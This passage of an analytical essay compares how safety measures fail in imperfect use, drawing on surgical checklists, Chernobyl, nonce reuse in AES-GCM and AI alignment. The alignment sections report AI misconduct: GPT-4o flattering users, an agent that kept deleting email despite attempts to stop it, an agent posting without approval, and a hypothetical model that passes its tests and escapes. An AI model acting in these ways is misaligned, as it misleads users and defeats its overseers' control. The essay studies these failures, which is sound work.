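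The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team had helped to develop the checklist, made a similar case in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He pointed out that Ontario's hospitals had received no team training and that nobody had tracked what they did. In Britain, where hospitals had also reported near-universal use, observers found that staff followed the critical elements in 9% of cases. Gawande compared the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug.

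Gawande also thought the study too small to detect a modest benefit. One operation in five was on the eye, where almost nobody dies, and the fall in deaths of about 9% came close to statistical significance. He could be right about a modest benefit. A rough calculation shows that Ontario's results are compatible with anything from no change to a fall of nearly a fifth, but not with the halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

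Urbach and colleagues noticed that few of their critics had considered that the checklist might not work. They doubted the original finding that it halved deaths, because its components together should have achieved less and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. Many items had also been standard practice in North America for years. They further argued that before-and-after studies overstate a checklist's benefit if they count only operations where staff completed it, because staff tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. That objection is sound in general but does not apply to the study by Haynes and colleagues, which enrolled consecutive patients whether or not the team had completed every step.

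Another explanation is that a checklist may have little left to prevent in hospitals that are already fairly safe, in which case neither the checklist nor the people using it are at fault. According to a summary by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, Ontario's rates of death and complications before the checklist were comparable to the rates in earlier studies after hospitals adopted it.

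### Measuring whether people did it

Fidelity is how far people delivered a treatment as its designers intended, and researchers can measure it separately from the result. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, did this by watching video of 45 gynecological operations in Copenhagen. They used three measures:

- Compliance is whether the team went through each of the three stages at the right time. It was 100% for the first two and 80% for the last.
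- Quality is the share of items that someone said aloud. It was 47%, although the medical records for the same operations put it at 89%.
- Engagement is the share of people in the room who stopped what they were doing and paid attention. It averaged 76%.

These teams always used the checklist, but they used less than half of it. The staff had agreed to be recorded, so they may have been more careful than usual. On the other hand, the researchers counted only spoken items, so a nurse who silently checked a monitor got no credit. Evidence from one operating room in Denmark can't show what happened in Ontario, but it does show that Leape's suspicion about tick-boxes was reasonable.

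The better test is to help hospitals use the treatment and see what happens. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order, with lectures and written material for the staff. They compared each specialty's results before and after the checklist was introduced. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% when teams used all three parts of the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant.

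Haugen and colleagues also reported results for all 3,083 operations after the change, including 820 where the team used only part of the checklist or none of it. Complications fell by 7.5 percentage points across all operations and by 8.4 points in those where the team used the full checklist. The first figure is closer to a measure of effectiveness and the second to a measure of efficacy, and the two differ little. It follows that complications occurred in about 15% of the 820 operations without full use, still below the 19.9% before the change. Perhaps using part of a checklist is better than using none, or teams had picked up habits that they kept when they skipped the form. The mix of operations had also changed, though the researchers adjusted for that in their main analysis.

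In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary program to adopt the checklist. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) reports that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in those hospitals between 2010 and 2013, while it rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in 44 others. Gawande cites a program for American veterans' hospitals that included a day of team training, where deaths fell 18% compared with controls. The South Carolina hospitals chose to join the program and finished it, so they may have been improving in other ways, although death rates had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand.

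These studies make it likely that the checklist reduces complications when hospitals receive help in adopting it. The evidence that it halves deaths is much weaker. Ontario tested the policy of ordering every hospital to use the checklist, and the order produced little measurable benefit in three months. That result answers the question for a government considering such an order, whether Ontario's surgeons followed the checklist faithfully or ignored it.

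### When poor use explains too much

In an interview with AHRQ, *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape admitted to "a very strong bias" in favor of checklists and said his first thought on seeing the Ontario study was that something must be wrong with it. He may have been right. But if supporters credit the checklist whenever deaths fall and blame improper use whenever they don't, no change in deaths could count against the claim that the checklist works when properly used.

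Supporters of a treatment can always blame its failure on poor use, because use is never perfect. Even after the eight original hospitals introduced the checklist, teams still missed at least one of the six basic steps for 43% of patients. Deaths fell, so nobody made this argument, but if deaths had stayed the same, a supporter could have cited that figure as evidence that the teams had not really adopted the checklist.

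Researchers can keep the claim testable by deciding in advance what counts as proper use and measuring it without knowing how the patients fared. They also have to apply the same standard to successes. In Ontario, observers could have measured use in a sample of operating rooms. If deaths had fallen only in hospitals where teams said most items aloud, Leape's explanation would have gained a lot of support. If deaths had stayed flat even in those hospitals, he would have had to give it up or blame some other fault.

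Excluding the badly executed cases afterward is not enough, because those cases usually differ in other ways too. An emergency patient, for example, may be treated without the checklist and then die of the original injury. Researchers therefore normally count everyone assigned to a treatment and report results separately for those who received it properly, as Haugen and colleagues did.

The share of training episodes in which a grader could read a model's reasoning measures fidelity in this sense. Developers' own figures can be as inaccurate as hospitals', as Anthropic's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. But a developer that saves what its graders receive can count those episodes later, without relying on cameras or anyone's memory.

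### Where the comparison breaks down

The pill's typical-use failure rate of 7% is trustworthy because millions of women take it. Nobody has comparable numbers for training large AI models. A developer would need about 300 training runs in a row without a certain mistake to be 95% confident that it makes that mistake in fewer than 1% of runs. It trains far fewer leading models than that, and it changes its methods from one model to the next, while the pill stays much the same from one year's survey to the next. Researchers can do many small training runs and deliberately introduce mistakes, but these are more like animal trials than patient trials.

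Medical failures are also mostly independent. One woman's missed pill, for example, doesn't make another woman more likely to become pregnant. If 1,000 women use the pill for a year and each has a 7% chance of becoming pregnant, about 70 will, and the number will rarely be below 50 or above 90. Now suppose a developer has a 7% chance of making a mistake that spoils a model, and it runs 1,000 copies of that model. The average number of bad copies is again 70, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000, because a fault in the model is in every copy.

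Some accidents in medicine affect many patients at once, such as a contaminated batch of a drug, and medicine doesn't judge them by the outcome for the average patient. A health ministry can accept a contraceptive with a 7% failure rate because the failures happen one at a time and doctors can help each woman afterward, but it would not accept a 7% chance that every dose in the country was bad. Copies of an AI model that share a fault may also be doing different jobs for different companies, so the first people to notice the fault may each see only a small part of it.

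## When do engineers count a user's mistake as a design fault?

Doctors can tolerate many small failures because they usually happen to one patient at a time. Nuclear engineers and cryptographers face risks more like those of AI developers, since one reactor can contaminate half a continent and one encryption method may protect millions of connections. In both fields, some users have broken a rule that a system depended on, and experts have then had to judge the system.

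### Two verdicts on Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, the staff of unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, were running an electrical test during a planned shutdown. They wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could still power essential pumps until the diesel generators took over. The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m.

Soviet officials blamed the Chernobyl accident on the plant's staff. Time's *Soviet Union Anatomy of a Catastrophe* quotes one who attributed it to "a whole series of gross violations of operating regulations by the workers". INSAG, the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), largely agreed in a report the agency had requested, the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The group named errors and violations of procedure as the major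 factors, though it also mentioned features of the reactor that had amplified the errors. It warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

Six years later the group revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), which gave more weight to the reactor's design. The group published it with a 1991 report by a Soviet commission, which criticized the design even more severely.

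### How a shutdown system could add power

A reactor runs at a steady power when each splitting of a uranium nucleus leads, on average, to exactly one more. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, graphite slows down the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons. When it boils, steam takes its place, absorbs far fewer neutrons, and the reaction speeds up. That produces more heat and more steam. (In most Western reactors the water is also what slows the neutrons, so losing it tends to stop the reaction.) The size of the effect is

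change in reactivity = α · change in the percentage of steam

With partly used fuel, α was about 0.0002 to 0.00025, so replacing all the water with steam would have added 0.020 to 0.025 to the reactivity. A reactor becomes uncontrollable at about 0.005. Roughly that share of the neutrons emerge after a delay, which slows the reaction enough for people and machines to control it. Above that level the reaction grows without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply within a second. Losing all the water would therefore have added four to five times the limit. The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise to only twice the limit and then fall below zero, so that the reactor would shut itself down.

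With fresh fuel, α was negative and the reactor was much safer. α became positive because the designers let operators burn the fuel for longer, which was cheaper, and remove neutron absorbers from the core. The heating of the fuel still outweighed the effect of the steam, but only above about a fifth of full power, and the staff ran the test at about 6%.

Operators shut the reactor down by lowering control rods into the core from above. Each rod had a long section that absorbed neutrons, with a length of graphite hanging below it. The graphite was meant to make the rod more effective by keeping water out of the space the absorber left when it was raised. But when a rod was all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-meter core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction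 at the bottom of the core sped up for the first few seconds of the 18-second insertion.

How much this mattered depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. Operators expressed this as a margin, the equivalent number of rods still inserted, and their instructions told them to shut down if it fell to 15. The Soviet commission reported what later calculations found:

| Margin when the operator orders a shutdown | What the falling rods do |
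|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Slow the reaction strongly |
| About 15 rods | Slow it only weakly for the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Speed it up for the first eight seconds |

According to a calculation made after the accident, unit 4 had a margin of 8 rods just before the test. Its power had fallen almost to zero an hour earlier, and xenon, a waste product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. The operators had pulled out rods to compensate.

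At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. In 1986, INSAG believed that power was already climbing by then and that the rods came too late to stop it. The commission found nothing in the instrument records before that moment that called for intervention, and concluded that pressing the button had started the accident. It never established why the operator pressed it. INSAG was more cautious in its revision, which said that steam formed as the pumps slowed may have started the surge and that the rods were probably decisive in making it destructive.

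### Charges withdrawn and charges kept

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's position in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| They disabled the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | The procedures required this at low power |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had authorized it and it did not affect the accident, but leaving it off for 11 hours at half power showed a poor attitude to safety |
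| An operator's error let the power collapse before the test | Later reports suggested that there was no operator error as such |
| They ran all eight main pumps at excessive flow | No rule forbade using eight pumps, but the flow in some of them did break a rule |
| They kept too few rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than anyone had told them |
| They went ahead with the test in a condition it was not planned for | True, and INSAG found this the most reprehensible |

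INSAG's withdrawal of the charge about the turbines is the most revealing. In 1986 it wrote of the disabled shutdown signal, "This trip would have saved the reactor." But the signal would have dropped the same rods into the same core about half a minute earlier, and INSAG later accepted that this might well have destroyed the reactor then.

INSAG had also written that a computer printout showed the operator, just before the test, that too many rods were out, and that he should have shut down the reactor at once. The commission found that the plant's computer had recorded the raw data, but nobody calculated the margin from them until after the accident, at a different power station. Even if the operator had known, he would have had to press the emergency shutdown button to shut down at once. The commission thought that using the emergency system at any time in nearly an hour before the explosion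 would probably have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this.

The operators knew about the limit of 15 rods, but their instructions presented it as a way to keep power evenly spread across a very large core. Nobody had told them its main purpose, which was to ensure that the emergency system would work. No instrument in the control room displayed the margin, and the computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

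The designers had known about the rods for more than two years. Engineers had noticed the effect in late 1983 while starting up a reactor in Lithuania and Chernobyl's own unit 4. The chief designer's organization wrote to all plants with this type of reactor that it planned to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but it never imposed the limit or corrected the rods. INSAG gathered that most people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

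INSAG still faulted the operators. When they could not reach the planned power of 700 megawatts, they changed the test to suit the 200 they had. Some people told INSAG that this was acceptable because no rule forbade it, but INSAG was not persuaded. It also noted that with nearly all the rods fully withdrawn, the reactor could not have shut down quickly even if the rods had been well designed. The commission was more lenient about the low power but agreed that the staff had broken the rule on the margin. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for it, rejected even the revised account. His *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995) disputed its description of the cooling water. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but INSAG itself said that the account might change again.

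### When the safety system becomes the hazard

INSAG wrote that the control rods had a flaw that could have caused the Chernobyl accident, and that this mattered more than whether the rods were its final cause, which did not really matter. This judgment is about the design, so it would have been just as sound if the operators had been lucky that night.

Engineers can test for such a fault before anything goes wrong by asking whether a departure from procedure that they can expect from ordinary staff could turn the safety system itself into a hazard. Many mistakes only reduce protection, such as not fastening a seat belt. But at Chernobyl, having too few control rods in the core meant that shutting down the reactor could increase its power.

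The test requires the departure to be foreseeable, and this one was. At the Leningrad plant in 1975, operators had run an RBMK well below the 15-rod limit before an accident that damaged its fuel. The commission also described how a crew could reach much the same state as unit 4 without doing anything unusual. If an automatic system cut a reactor's power sharply, xenon would build up, and about an hour later the margin could be below 15 rods with the reactor at 200 to 300 megawatts. Trying to shut down might then have repeated the disaster. Psychologists who studied the Chernobyl staff found them "no better, but no worse" than staff at other Soviet plants.

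In 1986 INSAG recommended that plants be "as far as possible invulnerable to operator error" and to deliberate violations, which allowed for the fact that no machine can withstand everything its operators may do to it. But in this case a better design was clearly possible. On the WWER, another Soviet type of reactor, operators could withdraw the manual control rods completely and no rule forbade it. Since the same action was acceptable on one reactor and disastrous on the other, it makes sense to look for the fault in the reactor.

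The repairs support this. Engineers first set the rods to stop 1.2 meters inside the core, and later replaced them with rods that left no column of water underneath. They also added fast rods that work within 2.5 seconds. After these changes, the chief designer could say that the margin was needed to control how power was spread, as the operators had already believed.

The commission found that the old design had left many protective functions to the operators, on the assumption that they were completely reliable. It quoted a later admission from the institute responsible for the reactor's physics that safety "cannot be based on instructions". The design fault was arguably itself an organizational failure. The designers broke written Soviet standards, one of which required the emergency system to stop the reaction quickly and reliably when someone pressed the button. They then failed to follow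 up their own warning letter. INSAG accepted this too, and found the same poor attitude to safety among designers, regulators and operators. People are still to blame when the fault is in the design, but the designers are the ones who have to act. Correcting the rods took one decision by the designers, whereas relying on the rule required every shift at every plant to follow it for decades.

### A number that must never repeat

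Cryptographers faced a similar question about AES-GCM, a common method for encrypting traffic between web browsers and servers. It also attaches a tag to each message, a short code that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. For each message the sender needs a nonce, a number that can be public but must never repeat with the same key.

The key and the nonce together determine a long string of random-looking bits, S. The sender combines S with the message P to get the encrypted message C:

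C = P ⊕ S

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the sender uses a nonce twice, both messages get the same S, and anyone who intercepts them can cancel it out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The eavesdropper now knows exactly where the two messages differ, without knowing the key. If part of one message is predictable, such as a standard header, the eavesdropper can read the same part of the other directly. The Pwnie Awards' *The 2016 Pwnie Nominee For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2016) compares the difficulty to breaking a toy cipher.

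The damage to the tag is worse. For a message of a single 16-byte block, with nothing else attached, the tag is

T = C · H² ⊕ L · H ⊕ M

where L encodes the message's length, M is a mask that depends on the key and the nonce, and H is a secret number that stays the same for every message under that key. If two such messages share a nonce, L and M cancel, which leaves

T₁ ⊕ T₂ = (C₁ ⊕ C₂) · H²

The attacker can see everything in this equation except H. The equation uses a special arithmetic in which one can always take a square root and divide by anything but zero, so the attacker can solve for H. (Longer messages give a longer equation, which may have several solutions to try.) With H, the attacker can alter other messages sent under the same key and give them valid tags, so the recipient's software accepts them. This method therefore also fails the test from Chernobyl, because repeating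 one number can make the safety check approve a forged message.

Cryptographers had known about this attack for years, and the rules for methods of this kind forbid repeating a nonce. Böck, Zauner and colleagues (2016), in *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, scanned the internet for servers that broke this rule and found 184 web servers repeating nonces. Their owners included large corporations, financial institutions and a credit card company, according to the white paper on the same work. The researchers also built a working attack that inserted content of their choice into an encrypted connection.

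That is a tiny share of the web's servers, but their owners presumably believed their connections were secure. TLS 1.2, the version of the web's encryption protocol then in use, required programmers to supply a nonce but gave no guidance on how to generate one, and some programmers did it incorrectly.

More than 70,000 other servers chose their nonces at random, which is safe until two happen to coincide. Wong (2016), in *Breaking https' AES-GCM (or a part of it)*, put the chance of a repeat at more than 50% after 2³² messages, or about 4.3 billion. With n messages and a random part of 64 bits, the usual approximation is

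chance of a repeat ≈ 1 − e^(−n² / 2⁶⁵)

which gives 39% at that point and reaches 50% at about 5.1 billion. In either case, a busy server that keeps the same key for long enough will eventually break the rule, even though nobody has made a new mistake.

### Encryption that survives the mistake

The claim that AES-GCM is secure if used correctly still held. Its mathematical proof assumes that nonces never repeat, and the 184 servers had repeated them, so a cryptographer could have blamed the servers' owners rather than the algorithm.

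Phillip Rogaway and Thomas Shrimpton had already gone further in 2006. They defined a kind of encryption, now called misuse-resistant, that comes with a guarantee about what remains secure after a nonce repeats. In their method, the sender first computes a value V from the nonce and the whole message, and then uses V to generate the random-looking bits:

V = F(K₁, N, P)

C = P ⊕ S(K₂, V)

K₁ and K₂ are secret keys, N is the nonce and F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without K₁. If the sender repeats a nonce but the messages differ, V will almost certainly differ too, so the messages get different strings S and an eavesdropper can't cancel them out. V also serves as the tag. The recipient decrypts the message, computes V again and rejects the message if the two values don't match.

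The rules prohibit repeating a nonce, but *AES-GCM-SIV* (Gueron, Langley and Lindell, 2019) describes repeated nonces as "a worry in practice". It sets out a practical encryption method that does "not fail catastrophically" when a nonce is repeated. The method was published as RFC 8452, one of the numbered documents in which engineers specify how the internet works, though this one is informational rather than an official internet standard.

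If the sender repeats both a nonce and a message, an eavesdropper can still tell, because the encrypted versions are identical. This is unavoidable, since a fixed procedure always gives the same output for the same inputs. Suppose a broker sends either "sell" or "hold" every morning under the same key and nonce. An eavesdropper can see which mornings had the same instruction, and after learning what the broker did on one of them will know all the rest. But the eavesdropper can't read a message that has not appeared before, and can't forge one.

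The guarantee makes the new method somewhat slower than AES-GCM. Gueron and colleagues report that decryption takes at most about 5% longer for messages of several kilobytes. Encryption is slower because the software has to go through each message twice, once to compute V and once to encrypt. It therefore can't start sending a message until it has the whole message, which is awkward for a live video call. In ordinary use, the new method has the advantage that it can encrypt up to 2⁵⁰ messages with one key, compared with 2³² for AES-GCM, according to *AES-GCM-SIV: Specification and Analysis*.

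Misuse resistance covers only one mistake. It doesn't help a company that accidentally publishes its key, or a programmer who forgets to check the tag. Other cryptographic systems have different weak points. The Pwnie Awards note that in one common method for digital signatures, a programmer can create an opening for attackers by accidentally leaving a single byte of a 32-byte nonce at zero. A buyer can learn what a product will and won't withstand from the claim "secure even if nonces repeat, except that identical messages look identical", but not from the claim "robust to user error".

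TLS 1.3, the successor to TLS 1.2, still allows AES-GCM but takes the choice of nonce away from the programmer by deriving it from the running number of each record in a connection. This reduces the average damage from a mistake by making a repeated nonce much less likely, whereas AES-GCM-SIV reduces it by making the repetition much less harmful. The TLS 1.3 approach may be enough where software can reliably count its messages. AES-GCM-SIV is more useful where it can't, for example when several machines share a key or a computer restarts from an old backup and reuses numbers.

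### Where the comparison with alignment breaks

Cryptographers could define correct use exactly, and a program can check whether two nonces are equal. Alignment researchers can state some of their conditions almost as exactly, such as the condition that graders must not see a model's reasoning, but they can't yet specify which harmless data will weaken a model's refusals. Nobody can, so a company has no rule about such data to follow or break.

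They also can't prove what a mistake will do. The guarantee for AES-GCM-SIV covers any messages and nonces an attacker might choose, as long as AES is sound and the sender stays within the stated limits, but an experiment on a language model covers only the questions the experimenters asked. GPT-4o, trained partly on insecure code, did well on the standard questions but not when the prompt requested Python strings. No theorem connects the two results or limits how the model would behave on a third kind of prompt.

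Nuclear engineers were in between. They had equations for the reactor, but the Soviet commission noted that computer models good enough for this design became available only shortly before the accident. Even then, changing the assumed starting distribution of power by up to 20% could change the calculated power after 6.5 seconds, while it was still rising, from 31 times the initial level to 64 times. Soviet institutes still disagreed in 1990 about whether the rods alone could have destroyed the core, but engineers already knew that the rods could add reactivity because they had measured it in 1983. All reactors of this type had rods with the same flaw, so a measurement at one was a warning about the others. A result from a small language model is a much weaker warning about a large one.

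The test from Chernobyl can still be useful without a proof or a complete theory. Researchers usually compare a technique applied with a mistake to the same technique applied correctly. To find out whether a mistake turns the technique into a hazard, they should also compare it with a model that never had the technique:

B(mistake) > B(no technique)

where B is again the share of bad responses. The 2019 sign error clearly meets this condition. The rule that labelers must reject obscene text had become the model's target, and GPT-2 would have written far less of it with no training from human preferences at all. The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4 probably doesn't meet it. The early versions lacked a protection, but there is no sign that the rest of their safety training made them more obedient to harmful system prompts.

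Inoculation prompting can fail in the more serious way. The developer has to remove the permission to misbehave from the prompt before release, and forgetting to delete a line is a very ordinary mistake. When Dubiński and colleagues put the line back in their experiment with Hitler's persona, the inoculated model adopted the persona far more often than models that had never been inoculated. They found much weaker effects in conditions closer to how companies train their models, so the same mistake may do less harm there. A developer could check by deliberately leaving the line in and testing the model before release.

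## How carefully will AI developers apply the techniques they have?

Inoculation prompting depends on somebody deleting a line from the prompt before release. People who agree about how the technique works can still disagree about whether a company will remember to do this. Much of the dispute over the difficulty of alignment is likewise about developers' competence.

### As hard as a steam engine

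Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph to compare views on how hard it will be to align a superintelligent AI. Its scale runs from trivial, through building the steam engine, the Apollo Moon landings, and P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science), to impossible.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, discussed the graph in November 2025. He wrote that if developers only have to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect, the problem is at the trivial or steam-engine end of its difficulty scale. He doesn't expect developers to fail at this, though he grants that they could and that it would be embarrassing. But he thinks alignment may well be as hard as Apollo, because nobody has yet had to oversee a system whose work is too complex to follow. People can still check current models by reading what they do.

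Hubinger's remark about the easy end of the scale is a judgment about people. In Carlsmith's terms, it is an estimate of the chance of failure if the problem is easy. Someone could agree with Hubinger about where on the scale the problem probably lies and still reject that estimate.

Michael Dickens rejected this view in January 2026, in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. He points out that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not build a steam-powered vehicle until 1769. Cugnot gave it no brakes, since no earlier steam machine had needed them, and allegedly drove it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing they will die if they get it wrong. Steam engines were a manageable problem because people could crash one and build another.

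Dickens describes two ways to fail at an easy problem. In one, a developer aligns a model that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous, then scales up to superintelligence. The old techniques fail on the new model. Small adjustments would fix them, but the model is clever enough to pass the tests and escapes before anyone makes those adjustments. In the other, a developer knows how to do the work but skips it, because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power. Dickens thinks a sufficiently careful company could avoid these failures, but that no leading company has credibly shown it would.

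Several commenters objected. One thought that Olah's scale, read charitably, already includes such difficulties, so a problem that allows only one attempt isn't a steam-engine problem. Another took the scale to measure total effort, in something like person-hours, whatever form the safety problems take. A third asked how Dickens got from "possible" to "likely". Developers will train many smaller systems before the dangerous one, and if the last few increases in size brought no new kind of failure, Dickens would need a further argument to show that the next one probably will.

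These objections are strong against the first of his scenarios. If Olah's scale already counts the lack of a second chance, Dickens and Hubinger may agree about the facts and disagree only about the label. The objections are weaker against the second scenario, because a company that skips the work can fail at a problem of almost any difficulty.

Neither scenario contains an ordinary error. In one the technique isn't good enough, and in the other the company chooses not to use it. Dickens leaves out the company that does the relatively easy work but makes a mistake in it. Person-hours are a poor measure for that case, because repairing a noticed mistake adds hours to the total, while an unnoticed mistake adds none and can still ruin the result.

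### Could and won't

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that most published stories of AI takeover set a brilliant AI against reasonably capable humans because their authors want to persuade skeptics that even capable humans could lose. It says too little attention has gone to scenarios where the AIs are only somewhat better than people at the relevant work and win because people keep failing to respond.

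Its evidence is a list of embarrassing events, starting with the sign error of 2019. In another, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab connected an AI agent to her real email and had to run to her computer when it began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it. Another agent at Meta posted an answer without approval, and an employee who followed the advice temporarily exposed sensitive data to colleagues without permission to see it.

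Such a list shows that these things happen at companies with plenty of skilled staff, but not how often, because the essay picked the events for being embarrassing and nobody counts the days without such incidents. Many of the scenarios it recommends studying also aren't errors. They include a government ordering a company to switch off its safety measures, people openly helping a misaligned AI, and companies rejecting an alignment technique because it raises costs by 2%.

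A commenter pointed out that incompetence also makes it harder to build dangerous AI. Research depends on many things working, so a civilization this clumsy might wreck its chip factories or fill its software with bugs before it built AI that could kill everyone. This is a fair point about extinction, but it gives little reassurance about lesser disasters.

Another commenter said that optimists often say people *could* solve alignment with some approach, while pessimists may agree but think people won't, because the organizations involved won't be competent enough. The commenter suspected that this disagreement explains a lot of the variation in people's overall outlook, though other factors also matter a lot.

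If pessimists mainly doubt that developers will apply their techniques carefully, some technical results will change fewer minds than researchers hope. A clean experiment showing that inoculation works should encourage an optimist, but a pessimist who never doubted the technique learns nothing about the company that will use it. Exactly where alignment falls on Olah's scale of difficulty also matters less to such a pessimist. One critic of the industry writes that alignment's difficulty is not quite the crux for him, because he doubts that AI companies could manage even a problem as hard as the Moon landing.

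Experiments can show whether an alignment technique could work, but evidence about whether developers will apply it carefully has to come from what companies do when they are busy. Companies seldom publish that unless something has gone wrong.

### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and soon withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing what they said, including harmful ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

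OpenAI's fuller account, *expanding on sycophancy*, describes the evidence the company had before the release. Its offline evaluations, which it runs before the public sees a model, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had people researching related issues, but its release process included no test that tracked it.

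According to the journalist Carl Franzen, OpenAI admitted that it overrode its expert testers because a broader group of users had given positive feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake in the affair.

People weighed two kinds of evidence here and trusted the wrong one. This was an ordinary error of judgment, not a technical one like reversing a sign or losing a dataset, and it is in some ways forgivable. A company that held back every update a tester found slightly off might never release anything, and nobody has published a list of the hunches that proved unfounded.

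But the numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. An A/B test that measures whether users like a model will tend to favor a flattering one, at least in the short run, so this test was biased toward sycophancy. The offline evaluations couldn't correct the bias because none of them measured it. Only the testers were able to detect the problem, and they detected it vaguely. Some of the company's staff understood the risk, but the release process had no step at which they could use that knowledge to stop an update.

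The changes OpenAI promised afterward deal with part of this. *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (Constellation Research, 2025) reports that the company would test for behavior and personality problems as it would for any safety risk. Franzen lists hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as concerns that could now block a release, and reports that the company came to see feedback from expert users as essential alongside quantitative data. This rule is much like the cord that OpenAI's researchers wanted to give their labelers in 2019. It works if someone feels entitled to block a release on a hunch when the metrics look fine.

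This case can support either side. A leading developer, with good staff and several layers of testing, released a faulty model to a very large number of people. Users noticed quickly, and the company rolled the update back, explained what went wrong and changed its process. Hubinger could cite it to show how developers cope in an easy world, and Dickens could answer that they coped only because they got a second try.

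### What a careful project would look like

In 2017 Yudkowsky drafted a description of a project that he would trust to build AI with general, human-level abilities or better. MIRI held it back for five years. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, names six qualities and grades each from "token" upward. A project has token security if random people can't wander through the building, for instance, and improving security if your little brother can't steal the code. His standard for "adequate" is much higher:

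| Quality | What Yudkowsky counts as adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, fully understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Everyone accepts the need for secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
| Operational security | Major governments can't quietly steal the work without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders explicitly aim to preserve human values, and put not destroying humanity first |
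| Alignment mindset | A technical lead with nearly unlimited authority can invent deep new safety measures, and the project writes down its assumptions and monitors whether they are true |
| Resources | The project can get things done two years ahead of anyone else |

Most of Yudkowsky's discussion concerns theft, motives and rivalry. He doesn't mention code review, or any check that a dataset went into a training run. A project could be adequate on four or five of his six dimensions and still train a model on a score with its sign flipped.

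Two of his requirements bear on ordinary error. One is the two-year lead, which would give staff time to check their work. No company seems to have such a lead or to behave as if it did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and that OpenAI had paused some work, but that neither company was stopping.

Yudkowsky also asked that a project write down its assumptions and monitor them. "No grader sees the model's reasoning" is such an assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI had both stated it publicly, and both broke it because for a long time neither had a reliable way to monitor it. OpenAI's automated scan for leaks came late, but it is a step toward what Yudkowsky asked for.

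Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone can write down an alignment scheme, hand it to a brilliant programmer with ordinary caution, and see it succeed. He argues that some ideas in the scheme will be wrong or missing, and that somebody has to notice this before the disaster and think of something new. If he is right, following instructions carefully won't be enough, because the instructions will need correcting along the way. But the draft is from 2017, before any of the models described so far existed, and it describes one secretive project with a long lead, which doesn't much resemble the present industry.

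Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an alignment researcher, takes his standard from engineering. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere. He didn't build these himself, but he saw how people worked when a device had to succeed the first time. They knew exactly what the device should do in every situation that mattered and understood in depth why it would do so. Then they ran many kinds of tests and compared the numbers with that understanding, so that a mismatch would reveal a problem nobody had thought of.

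A specification for such a sensor might require a measurement every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift below fixed limits, over a stated range of conditions. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had recommended that people worried about AI write specifications too, perhaps 300 pages long. In his reply, Byrnes doubts that this is possible for the kind of AI that companies most want to build, which could found and run an innovative business by itself. In 1994 nobody could have told Jeff Bezos how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. Byrnes thinks it doesn't help much to specify only what the AI must *not* do, since nobody knows how to guarantee even "don't break the law" with the thoroughness of a missile engineer.

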